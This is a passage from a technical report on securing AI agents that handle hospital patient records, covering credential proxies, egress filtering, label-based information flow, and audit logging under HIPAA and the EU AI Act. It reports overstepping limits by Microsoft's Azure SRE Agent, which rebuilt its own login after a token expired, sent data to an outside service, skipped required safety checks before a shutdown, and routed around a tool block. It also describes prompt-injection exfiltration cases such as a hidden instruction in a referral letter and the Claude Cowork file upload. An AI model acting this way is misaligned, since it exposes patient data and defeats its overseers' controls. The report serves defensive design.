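The proxy can't add a key to a request that the agent's program has already encrypted. The program can send the request to the proxy unencrypted over a local connection, and the proxy can add the key and encrypt the request before sending it out. Otherwise the proxy has to decrypt the request, add the key and encrypt it again, which works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. In both cases the proxy can read the patient data that passes through it, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

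A credential proxy prevents theft of the key by keeping it out of the agent's files, memory and model input, but the agent can still misuse the access the key gives. If a hidden instruction makes the agent request all 600 patients' results, and the proxy's list allows any request to the results service, the proxy adds the key to each request. In the PocketOS incident, a proxy could have kept the Railway token away from the agent, but if it had accepted any Railway command, it would still have added the token to the one that deleted the database.

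The key itself therefore needs narrow rights, and the proxy should accept only the requests the task needs. For a discharge summary, the proxy could let the agent read one patient's results and refuse all other requests. The proxy must also identify which agent sent each request, or one physician's agent could use another's access. ZTAC's broker requires signed requests because any process under the same user account can connect to it.

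### When the limits are wrong

A narrow grant can leave out something important, such as an allergy recorded during an earlier admission. A hospital can reduce this risk by selecting files by clinical content instead of date, so that allergies and long-term conditions are always included. It could also have the agent draft summaries for past patients, once with the narrow grant and once with the full chart, and have clinicians check for omissions. YoloFS lists refused accesses in the final review, so a physician could see if the agent had tried to open an older note, but the list would not include relevant notes the agent never tried to open.

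People may also remove limits that are too tight. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a sandbox did not suit the work, often because it blocked legitimate tasks. Coding tools then offered to run the failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers encouraged users to turn it off entirely. One user disabled deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

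Asking the user about each exception works only if the user reads the question. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed actions to run without individual approval. Another common problem was that the approval message showed a command but not the files it would affect. A physician can judge a request to read "the allergy list from the 2024 admission" much more easily than a request to run a script.

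Better systems can reduce the number of permission questions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. In a separate test of 100 tasks, GAAP asked 1.5 questions per task when it saved earlier answers and 3.8 when it didn't. At GAAP's lower rate, a clinician with three discharges a day would answer four or five questions, few enough to read carefully. But software approved every request in the YoloFS test, and Stanley and colleagues set most permissions in advance in the GAAP test, so neither shows how well people would judge the questions.

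Saved approvals can also outlast the need for access. YoloFS and GAAP can both save a decision for later tasks, which is convenient for a summary template the agent uses every day. But approval to access a patient's chart should expire with the task, because it could otherwise still be in force months after the patient has gone home.

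## What can still leak through access the agent is allowed?

An agent that has access only to the files it needs can still leak their contents. The kernel controls whether a process may open a file or connect to a server, but it doesn't check what the file says or whether the recipient should know it. An agent that may read a record and send messages can therefore put the record in a message using only permitted system calls.

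### A disclosure made of permitted steps

Suppose the hospital extends the discharge-summary agent's task, so that the agent also emails the finished summary to the patient's next clinic through the hospital's mail server. The patient's folder contains an old psychiatric assessment that the clinic doesn't need. It also contains a referral letter with a hidden instruction to attach every document in the folder. If the model follows the instruction, the agent's processes take these steps:

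1. They open and read the assessment. The agent may read everything in this folder.
2. They write a message in the draft folder, which the agent may change.
3. They connect to the mail server, a permitted destination.
4. They send the message over that connection.

Leaking data can take the same kinds of steps as sending a correct summary. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for a security layer between agents and the operating system, calls checks on system calls "semantically blind" for this reason. In its example, the kernel can't distinguish a file write that follows from sound reasoning from one that follows from a false entry in the agent's memory. Stricter permissions don't solve this. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, access control either allows or denies a request for a resource, and it has to allow the request when the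 agent needs the resource for its work.

Removing the mail connection helps a lot, because the physician then decides where the draft goes. But the assessment can still reach the clinic if it is one sentence in a long draft and the physician misses it. The runtime also continues to send everything the agent reads to the model service.

### What an egress filter can check

An egress filter can work at three levels of detail:

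| Level | What the filter checks | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The server's IP address and port | Data sent to another website at the same address |
| Domain | The website's name | Data sent to any account or function on that website |
| Web request | The type of request, the page and sometimes the account | Data inside a request that fits the rules |

Domain filters are common because website names are easier to list than IP addresses, which can change. The proxy in Anthropic's sandbox software checks the name a program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic by default. A malicious program may be able to get around the proxy by giving a permitted name when it connects and a different name inside the encrypted request. This technique, called domain fronting, can work when one hosting company serves both websites.

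A filter on web requests has to read them, so it needs either unencrypted requests or a proxy that decrypts them. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option in the cloud version of Codex that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the request types that programs normally use to fetch information. This option would block the attack in OpenAI's example, in which a script posts part of a project's history to an outside server. But a GET request can carry data too, because a program can write a patient's diagnosis into the web address it asks for. A filter built for one service can be more exact. For example, Anthropic's proxy for the version-control program Git checks the login token, the branch name and the destination repository.

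Broad lists of allowed domains weaken any of these filters. OpenAI's preset list for software development has about 70 domains, including `github.com`, where anybody can open an account and receive files. Anthropic warns that allowing this domain may let data out.

Even a short list of allowed domains can let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect only to certain domains, including Anthropic's own `api.anthropic.com`. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes how the security firm PromptArmor got files out through that domain. The attack gave the agent the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service and had it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to the user's virtual machine.

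The discharge-summary agent is open to the same attack, even if the model service is its only outside connection. The hospital's credential proxy should therefore discard any key that arrives with a request and insert the hospital's own. It should also refuse requests for functions the agent doesn't need, such as file storage.

### What the model provider receives

When the model runs in a provider's data centre, the provider receives every passage that the model reads. An egress filter can't prevent this without stopping the agent. The hospital can edit the requests first in its own proxy, since Anthropic's software can send them there unencrypted. The proxy could replace names and record numbers with codes and restore them in the reply. But a rare disease and a date of admission may still identify the patient, and the model needs both to write the summary.

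The hospital can also use a contract to limit what the provider does with the text. HIPAA generally requires a written agreement with a company that handles protected health information on a hospital's behalf. The agreement can restrict how the provider uses the text, limit how long the provider keeps it, and require the provider to report breaches. The hospital's kernel does not enforce these terms, so the hospital usually has to rely on audits and the provider's assurances.

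Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in customers' cloud systems, shows what such terms need to cover. Microsoft says the agent discards raw query results after a conversation but keeps the conversation until somebody deletes it. According to Microsoft's *Network Controls*, traffic to the model always travels over Microsoft's network, so it never passes through the customer's firewall.

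In April 2026, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded a flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* (2026) explains that the service checked whether a caller's login token was valid but not whether the caller belonged to the right customer. Outsiders could therefore see live chats, the model's reasoning, tool calls and credentials. Neither a contract nor a customer's own file permissions would have stopped them.

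Running the model on the hospital's own computers keeps patient text from reaching the provider at all, which a contract can't do. The egress filter can then refuse all outside connections. But the hospital has to buy and maintain the hardware, and it can't use models offered only as a service. It also becomes responsible for securing the model server, whose memory and logs may hold text from every patient. If a local model writes good enough summaries and the hospital has staff to secure the server, local hosting is the better choice for its most sensitive records.

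### Two users in one context

Separate accounts keep two physicians' files apart until one runtime reads both. The runtime can then put text from both into the same model input, which has nothing like file permissions to separate them.

Text can also leak from one user to another through an agent's memory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group, learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in shared notes. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises those notes and reveals unpublished work. The agent wrote the notes itself, so no one has opened a forbidden file.

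*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial users in which any of three measures blocked this route: storing each user's notes separately, filtering notes by owner during a search, or checking the owner again before the notes enter the model's input. But the check has to cover every way an agent can reach the notes. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a memory service that correctly identified each agent but did not check that identity when the agent requested a note by its number. An agent could therefore read another group's notes until the developers fixed the fault the next day.

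### Fresh contexts and separate stages

The simplest remedy is to start each task with a new process, an empty history and no notes from other users. The agent then has no data from earlier tasks to mix in, but it also loses the physician's preferred layout for summaries and has to read the chart again for each follow-up task. The hospital can restore some of this convenience with read-only templates that contain no patient data.

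A fresh context doesn't protect an agent from hostile text in its own task. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested this with two simulated robots. When one model call controlled both, instructions hidden in the first robot's observations also affected the second in 60% of runs in one test and all runs in another. Separate calls stopped the spread, but each robot still followed instructions hidden in its own observations. These percentages are rough because each condition had only five runs.

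Dividing a task into stages limits what such instructions can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex's cloud service does this. A setup stage has network access and can use secrets to install software. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has allowed internet access. A hospital could similarly separate reading the chart from sending the approved summary.

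The text that passes between stages can still carry an attack or a secret, and Sandlock doesn't check it. Willison proposed a stricter arrangement in 2023, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls the Dual LLM pattern. One model plans the work and never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the text but can't call tools. The runtime stores the second model's output under a name, such as `medications`, and the planner can put it in the draft without reading it. An instruction in the referral letter can make the medication list wrong, but it can't add an email to the plan.

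This makes the agent much less flexible. If the letter mentions an allergy to a drug the patient now takes, the planner doesn't receive that information, so it can't respond by checking the older notes. The runtime can give the planner limited answers, such as yes or no to "Does the letter mention an allergy?", but someone has to think of the question beforehand.

### Labels that follow the data

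Ordinary permissions no longer apply to the contents of a file once a process has read them. Information-flow control keeps a rule attached to the data by labelling each item and giving anything derived from it a label at least as strict. If text $z$ comes from texts $x$ and $y$, and $R$ is the set of people who may read each one, then

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

Suppose the physician and the next clinic may read the hospital notes, and the physician and the insurer may read a billing letter. Only the physician may then read a text that draws on both. The rule in *Optimizing Agent Planning* lets a tool send data only if every recipient may read it, so the runtime would refuse to send that text to the clinic.

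Labels can also record how much data is trusted. *SPA* (2026) describes systems that combine the labels of everything in the planner's input and check each tool call against the combined label. After the model has read an outside letter, such a system could stop it from deleting files or sending messages, even if no secret is involved.

Nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a model's input affected which parts of its output, so a cautious system has to assume that every output depends on the entire input. In the example, once the agent has read the billing letter, the runtime must refuse to send the clinic anything the model writes afterwards, even a summary based only on the notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. It suggests labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input, but estimates lose some of the certainty that made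 labels attractive. GAAP avoids the problem by keeping private values out of the model, which works for filling in forms but not for writing summaries.

### Approving outgoing messages

A person can make judgments that can't be written into a permission, such as whether a clinic needs to know about an old psychiatric assessment. In the example hospital, each clinician would approve about three summaries a day, which they have to read anyway. The approval screen should show the recipient, the full text and every attachment. The runtime must then send exactly that version, or an agent could change the message after approval.

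Human approval delays messages and works badly when there are many. Users tire of approving every step, so Anthropic built an automatic mode for Claude Code that approves safer actions. Its engineers concede that any defence based on probabilities will sometimes miss an attack. Human reviewers will sometimes miss one too, particularly when a message hides data in a form that is hard to notice.

### The case for checking meaning: AgentKernel

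If the kernel can't judge meaning and people can't read everything, software might do some of the judging. Zou and colleagues propose this in AgentKernel. The system would control every route between the agent and its model, tools and stored data. For the discharge summary, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A trusted process outside the agent holds its signing key and a signed statement of its maximum permissions.
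2. The system marks the referral letter as coming from outside. Fixed rules look for known attack phrases, and a small language model judges whether the letter is trying to steer the agent. Another check looks for manipulation spread over several messages.
3. Each item the agent saves to memory gets its own labels for trust and secrecy.
4. Before a tool runs, fixed rules compare the request with the agent's permissions. If the case is unclear or the stakes are high, a language model judges whether the action fits what the physician asked for.
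5. The system lists the files and network destinations this one tool call may use. It enforces the list through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel.
6. Afterwards, it compares the recorded actions with the agent's plan and flags any action that the agent reported but never took.

The permissions that apply are only those on which all the parties agree:

$$S_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{dev}} \cap S_{\text{ops}} \cap S_{\text{ctx}}$$

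Here $S_{\text{dev}}$ is what the developer allows, $S_{\text{ops}}$ is what the hospital allows, and $S_{\text{ctx}}$ is what the system allows in the current situation. This is a sound way to use a fallible checker, because its mistakes can't give the agent more access than the developer and the hospital have already granted.

AgentKernel's labels are meant to avoid label explosion. If a session contains a user's preference, a private email and an extract from a public web page, one label for the whole session would mark everything as both secret and untrusted, even the harmless preference. Zou and colleagues would work out which sources support each saved item and label it accordingly. They acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between sources, so that a secret item gets too weak a label.

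They answer that the kernel's list still limits what a tool can do. That helps if the tool tries to contact an unlisted server, but not if it sends a mislabelled psychiatric assessment through the permitted mail server. If the language model in step 4 approves the email by mistake, the mail server goes on the list and the kernel lets the message through.

Zou and colleagues report no experiments on AgentKernel and say that tests of its speed and security under realistic conditions are still pending. Only argument supports the design so far, and nobody knows how many wrong disclosures it would stop or how many correct summaries it would block.

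### Can a checker be misled?

A checker that interprets language reads text that an attacker may have written. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models are "inherently confusable". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy such as Tymshare's compiler, but the NCSC doesn't expect a similar fix for language models. It advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack instead. Zou and colleagues partly accept this objection. They include their language-model checkers in the trusted computing base and say nobody has yet established how well these checkers resist attack.

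*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that tracks which records may have influenced the agent. If the agent tries to send something to a recipient whose status is unknown, a checker compares the outgoing text with those records. This lets it look for paraphrases and coded references that a filter reading only the message could miss. For the discharge summary, it could compare the email directly with the psychiatric assessment.

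A checker is more useful against accidental leaks than against attacks. One that catches 95% of accidental disclosures prevents most of that harm, because a careless agent isn't trying to get past it. An attacker is, so the checker then has the same weakness as the filters for hostile text that Willison distrusts. A hospital can reasonably use a checker to stop messages that other rules would allow, but shouldn't let its approval replace a missing permission.

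### Azure SRE Agent, a deployed compromise

Microsoft has combined fixed limits with some judgement of meaning in a product that customers use. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describe what its engineers learned from a year of running Azure SRE Agent. Four incidents, none of which involved an attacker, led them to redesign it:

- When its access token for GitHub expired, the agent read its own runtime's code and rebuilt the login procedure. It got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens.
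- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It found a customer's password in a code repository and repeated it in its report. It also stored the password in its memory, with a reminder not to use it.
- It was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because it remembered a similar case.

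Microsoft's redesign has four layers, each of which leaves some risk:

| Layer | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Tools run in a microVM behind a network filter, and the agent's runtime is elsewhere | The agent sends data to a permitted destination |
| Credentials | A proxy adds a credential that works for one tool call, destination and operation | A tool returns a password as ordinary text |
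| Approval | The agent reads freely, a person approves changes, and the system blocks deletions | The agent discloses what it has read |
| Caller's role | The tools, memory and credentials available depend on who is asking | The agent makes a mistake within the caller's own rights |

The fourth layer is meant to limit mixing between users. Before the model starts work, the caller's role determines which memory the agent can read or change. Mehta and Agarwal note that without this restriction, one user could teach a shared agent a habit that affects a more privileged user's session.

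The checks on meaning are the least finished. Microsoft is internally testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them. It is also building a separate guard that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. Mehta and Agarwal give no figures for how often any of the layers fail, but they report that the agent could get around a block on one tool by another route, a gap Microsoft has since closed.

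Customers also have to check their settings. Mehta and Agarwal say the sandbox blocks outgoing connections by default, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default network mode as "Unrestricted", which lets the agent reach any internet address. The documentation recommends a different mode for sensitive data. Microsoft's own service needs the same scrutiny. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) lists a second flaw, published in August and rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, that let a user gain rights they should not have had.

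A hospital couldn't copy the approval rules unchanged. They let the agent read freely and require a person to approve changes, which makes sense when the main danger is damage to a cloud system. With patient records, disclosure starts when the agent reads them, because the text goes to the model provider and may appear in an answer. The hospital would have to limit the agent to the records of the patient in its task and require approval before it sends anything out, even if sending it changes no record.

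## What must an audit log of an agent's work record?

Suppose the discharge-summary agent emails a summary to a patient's next clinic, and ten days later the clinic phones to ask why an old psychiatric assessment came with it. An investigator needs to know which records the agent read, which agent it was, whom it was working for, what instruction it followed and where the data went. This evidence has to be recorded as the agent works. Amazon Web Services' *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems* (2026) lists traces of agents' decisions among the records that customers lack, and warns, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." According to Zorz's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly advises federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they could use the logs when an attack comes.

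### From the investigator's questions to the fields

| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| Which records did the agent read? | Patient, document, version, time, and whether the attempt succeeded |
| Which agent was it? | Account, process, and the versions of the runtime and model |
| For whom was it working? | The person who made the request, and how the system verified that person |
| On what instruction? | The task, the tool call, and every text in the model's input at that moment |
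| Where did the data go? | Every recipient, including the model service, and the items each one received |

The investigator also needs to know which rule, if any, allowed the access. If a rule allowed it, the limit was too wide; otherwise, the limit failed and needs repair.

Sharma and Shah give a similar list of minimum fields and add a sequence number, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, separates audit from ordinary logging. Programmers write ordinary log messages to help find bugs, and each part of a system may log whatever its programmer thought useful. Tallam wants every decision about an agent's action to produce one record in a fixed format. The record would include the whole chain of people and agents who passed on the authority to act, the policy clauses behind the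 decision, and a report from each enforcing component on whether it carried out the decision. These reports could reveal, for example, that a mail proxy sent an email the policy had refused.

Here is an entry for the moment when the agent opened the psychiatric assessment:

```json
{
  "event": "ds-0417-023",
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:07:32.418Z",
  "task": "ds-0417",
  "tool_call": "call-09",
  "requested_by": "physician-22",
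  "verified_by": "hospital-login",
  "purpose": "discharge summary",
  "agent_account": "agent-0417",
  "user_id": 61417,
  "process_id": 48213,
  "software": {"runtime": "3.2.0", "model": "model-a-2026-11"},
  "action": "read",
  "command": "cat /task/source/D-1187.txt",
  "record": {"patient": "P-20881", "document": "D-1187", "version": 2},
  "decision": {"result": "allowed", "rule": "task-folder-read"},
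  "outcome": {"exit_code": 0, "bytes": 8214},
  "model_input": ["request-1", "D-1201", "D-1204", "D-1210"],
  "output_sent_to": ["model-service"]
}
```

Document D-1187 is the assessment, and D-1210 is the referral letter with the hidden instruction. The entry shows that the letter was already in the model's input when the model requested the assessment. It can't show that the letter caused the request, but it gives the investigator a short list of texts to read, and in this case those texts would probably show whether it did. A later entry for the email would list D-1187 as an attachment and the clinic's address as the recipient.

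### What the runtime can record

Only the runtime receives the physician's request, so only the runtime can record the purpose of an action. It can fill in almost every field in the sample.

The runtime records each tool call but not what the tool does afterward. If the model asks for `python collect.py`, the runtime records one call, even if the script opens 200 files. The agent can also influence what the runtime writes. If the agent's commands run under the same account as the runtime, a command can edit the log file. The model also writes the arguments of each tool call, so if a tool has a field for the reason, a hidden instruction can lead the model to enter a false one. The log should separate facts the runtime established itself, such as a physician's login, from statements that came from the model.

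### What the kernel can record

Linux's audit system records chosen system calls, and a program called auditd writes the records to disk. An administrator chooses the calls with rules such as this one:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S open,openat,openat2 -F uid=61417 -k ds-0417
```

The rule makes the kernel log a record, labeled `ds-0417`, whenever a 64-bit program under user ID 61417 finishes a call to open a file. Each record gives the time, the process, the program, the user ID, the login ID, the path and inode of the file, and whether the call succeeded. If `collect.py` opens 200 files, the log has 200 records for them, plus records for the program libraries that Python opened, which the investigator has to filter out. The rule doesn't log each later `read`, because a process may call `read` thousands of times on one file.

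eBPF programs can collect similar records more selectively. Such a program can note a process's control group, so if the launcher makes one for each task, the records show which task a process belonged to. It should take the file's identity from a point after the kernel has found the file. A path copied from the process's memory at the start of the call is open to the same race that threatens a careless supervisor. Sharma and Shah suggest using eBPF and the audit system together to detect unexpected system calls and attempts to bypass the runtime.

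Neither recorder captures why a process opened a file. The kernel identifies the psychiatric assessment as inode 774120 and records that `cat` opened it under a permitted account.

### What the record system can record

The hospital's record system stores each document's type and which patient it belongs to. But if `export` copies 14 documents into the task's folder, the record system logs the 14 copies but not what the agent later does with them.

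When an agent queries a database, the usual log of query texts may not show which records it read. Under the row-level rule for patient notes, the same query, `SELECT * FROM notes`, returns one patient's notes today and another's tomorrow. The log must therefore include the ID of each note the database returned. The row-level rule also requires a separate login for each task, so the login shows which task sent the query.

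| Recorder | What it knows about the assessment | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The physician, the purpose, the tool call and the model's input | Files that a script opens by itself |
| Kernel | The account, process, program and file | The physician's request and the reason |
| Record system | The patient, the type of document and the task that received a copy | What the agent did with the copy |

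### Why watching for changes is not enough

Developers often watch files with inotify, a Linux interface that notifies a program when something happens in a chosen folder. It's easy to use and needs no administrator rights. An inotify event gives the file's name and the kind of event, such as opening, reading or writing, but not the process or user responsible. If the physician, the agent and a backup program all open the assessment in the same minute, inotify reports three openings and the investigator can't tell them apart. It can also lose events when its queue fills up, and it doesn't report changes that another computer makes to a file on a shared network drive. A related interface, fanotify, gives the process number, but neither interface records the purpose of the access. On a ward, inotify is suitable for alerting a program that a new laboratory result has arrived, but it can't serve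 as the only audit log.

A log that records only changes misses what the agent read. The agent in the example opens 14 documents and creates one draft, so this log would show a single new file and look normal. Linux keeps a last-access time for each file, but by default it doesn't update this on every read, and the timestamp doesn't show who read the file. Database change histories have a similar gap. Programmers often build them with triggers, which are procedures that the database runs automatically when somebody adds, alters or deletes a row, but PostgreSQL has no trigger for `SELECT`, the command that reads rows.

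### One identifier in every log

The sample entry becomes much more useful when the other logs contain the same task number. The launcher should create `ds-0417` before the model starts work and pass it to each recorder:

1. The runtime writes it in every entry, along with a number for each tool call.
2. The kernel attaches it to each audit record as the rule's label.
3. The record system stores it with the list of documents that `export` copied, or the database has it in the name of the task's login.
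4. The credential proxy writes it beside each outgoing request.

One search then returns the physician's request, the documents supplied, the files opened and the messages sent. Sharma and Shah point out that none of this happens automatically on Linux or Windows, because neither system has a built-in way to represent an agent's goal. Someone has to program each step, and adding a kernel audit rule for a task requires administrator rights. The launcher should call a small trusted helper to add the rule, rather than run as root itself.

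Disagreements between the logs are evidence too. If the kernel logged that D-1187 was opened but the runtime logged no tool call that explains it, a script may have opened the file on its own, or someone may have removed an entry. If the runtime logged a successful read but the kernel has no matching record, either the audit rule has a gap or the runtime's entry is false. Matching entries across the logs requires closely synchronized clocks, and process IDs alone aren't enough because Linux reuses them.

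Logs will sometimes be incomplete. Tallam proposes that the surviving records should still set an outer limit on what could have happened, and that this limit should tighten as more records are found. A prototype of the core policy software met this requirement in every trial, but Tallam has not yet tested a full system with a live agent.

Narrow access limits the harm from a damaged log. At the hospital, if the individual read entries are lost but the record of the task's permissions survives, the investigator knows that the agent read at most 14 documents about one patient. If the agent used an account for the whole ward physician role, it might have read the records of any of 600 patients. The difference has legal consequences in the United States, where HIPAA's breach rules presume that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that it compromised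 the information. One factor is whether anyone acquired or viewed the information. The hospital must also notify HHS within 60 days of discovering a breach that affects 500 people or more, but can report a smaller one after the end of the year.

### What OpenClaw leaves behind

An investigator will often have to work with whatever the agent's software stores. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what OpenClaw stores. They installed it in a virtual machine running Debian Linux, performed one action at a time and copied the disk after each. Comparing successive copies showed which files each action had created, changed or deleted. They also read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it stores data.

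| Trace | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls with their arguments and results, and some of the model's reasoning | Deleting a session only renames the file |
| Runtime log | Start and end of each run and tool call, and connection events | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours when its logger starts |
| Copies of old settings | Earlier models, channels and permissions | No fixed period, but there may be gaps between copies |
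| Memory files | Facts about the user and daily notes | Until the agent or a person changes them |
| History of scheduled tasks | Times and outcomes of work that nobody requested at that moment | No fixed period |
| List of subagents | Tasks that the agent handed to helper agents | About an hour by default |

The transcript is the most detailed of these records. A tool call and its result share an identifier, `toolCallId`, which also appears in the runtime log, so an investigator can match entries in the transcript and the log. A call that is in the log but missing from the transcript suggests that somebody altered the transcript. For Telegram messages, the transcript can also contain the sender's name and fixed user number, which would help detect an impostor who had copied only a display name.

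For the clinic's complaint, these files would probably show that the agent opened the assessment and attached it to an email, provided it used its own tools for both. But the call came ten days later, and if OpenClaw had restarted in the meantime, the runtime log from the day of the email would be gone. That log would have been the easiest way to check the transcript.

Some other questions can't be answered from the files at any time. OpenClaw does not store the complete input it sent to the model, so an investigator has to estimate it from the transcript and from memory files that may have changed since. The transcript records the agent's edits to those files, but not edits a person made in a text editor. OpenClaw also doesn't explicitly record which tools were available at each moment. A hospital could fill most of these gaps with the `model_input` field and a kernel log of who opened the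 memory files for writing.

An audit log can't supply the parts of a model's reasoning that the provider withholds. OpenClaw, for example, saves only what the provider returns, which for leading models such as Claude and Gemini is a summary and an encrypted version of the rest. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research in which models often left out the cues that had influenced their answers. Investigators can use a reasoning summary as a lead to check, but it is weak evidence of why the agent did something.

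An agent may act differently when given the same request again, so if it leaves the assessment alone on a second run, that doesn't prove it did so on the first. When the two researchers repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular duties, although they had fixed every setting they could.

Their findings come from one version of OpenClaw on one kind of Linux. They did not examine network traffic or the computer's working memory, which might hold further evidence.

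### What HIPAA requires

The audit controls standard in HIPAA's Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires a hospital to have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. This includes an agent's runtime if it handles patient charts. The standard doesn't mention agents or list the fields a log must contain, so a hospital could satisfy it with a log that answers only some of the investigator's questions. It does require someone to examine the records, and a separate provision of the rule calls for regular review of audit logs and access reports.

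The required retention period for the log is less clear. The retention rule, 45 CFR 164.316(b)(2)(i), sets six years for written policies and for any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires a hospital to document, but it doesn't name audit logs. One can argue that a duty to record activity is a duty to document it, which would make the period six years. But the audit standard doesn't use the word "document", and the more natural reading is that the six years cover compliance paperwork, not every line of a raw log. A hospital should keep entries about security incidents for six years in any case, because the Security Rule expressly requires it to document incidents and their outcomes. Keeping compact versions of the other entries for six years avoids having to settle which reading is right.

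HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025 but has not adopted it. In mid-2026 it moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). HHS now lists the proposal among its long-term actions, a category for rules on which an agency expects no action within 12 months, according to LeadingAge, an association of services for older people. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* stresses that the existing rule remains fully enforceable. HHS published separate changes to the Privacy Rule in November 2026.

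### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people recognise risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which here would be the hospital. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. OpenClaw's 24-hour log would not meet the six-month minimum.

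None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they begin on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products.

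The discharge-summary agent may not be high-risk. Annex III covers areas such as employment, credit and emergency triage, and does not obviously cover drafting a summary for a physician to correct. If the software also recommended treatment, it could count as a medical device, and the later date would matter. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. So a hospital in Europe, like one in the United States, has to work out for itself that the log should name each document the agent read.

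### What NIST has published

The US standards agency NIST may eventually offer more detailed guidance. The aims of its AI Agent Standards Initiative include open-source protocols for agents and research on their security and identity. When NIST launched the initiative, it promised guidelines in the months ahead.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from February 2026, is the most relevant document so far. It proposes a project that would link each action to the identity of the agent that took it, and that identity to a particular user. The project would also track where prompts and other input came from. The draft raises several of the hardest points only as questions to the public, including how agents could log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Intent is harder to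 log reliably than actions, because a model's statement of its intent can be recorded faithfully and still be wrong. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with examples that it builds in its own laboratory from commercial products.

After the draft, NIST published a post about weak identity practices that drew on public comments. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth (2026), appeared in October. In the same month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and the agencies say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection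 as future work. None of these documents is a finished standard for agent logs, so a hospital that wants one now has to write its own.

### When the log becomes a second archive

A detailed log can contain the same information that the access limits were meant to protect. OpenClaw's transcripts contain complete messages and tool results, so if the agent prints a psychiatric assessment with `cat`, the whole assessment goes into the transcript. Deleting the session only renames the transcript file, so the text stays on the disk.

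If the example hospital, which has 43,800 discharges a year, kept full transcripts for six years, they would contain material from about 262,800 hospital stays. An agent limited to one patient would be adding to an archive far larger than the 600 records that the limit was supposed to keep out of reach.

The sample entry avoids most of this by storing the document's number and version instead of its text. An investigator with the right permission can look up the original in the record system. This works less well for sources that change or disappear, such as web pages and the agent's own notes. The runtime has to save a copy of those, preferably in a separate encrypted store that few people can open and that deletes its contents sooner than the main log.

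Sensitive details also get into logs by less obvious routes:

- File names can reveal a diagnosis, and the kernel records paths. Coded names such as `D-1187.txt` prevent this.
- Commands and database queries can contain names or passwords, so the runtime should pass these values to tools in a form that the log leaves out.
- Some systems log a hash, a short value calculated from the text, to show later whether the text has changed. If the text is only a date of birth, anyone can calculate the hash of every possible date and find the match. A hash that also depends on a secret key resists this.

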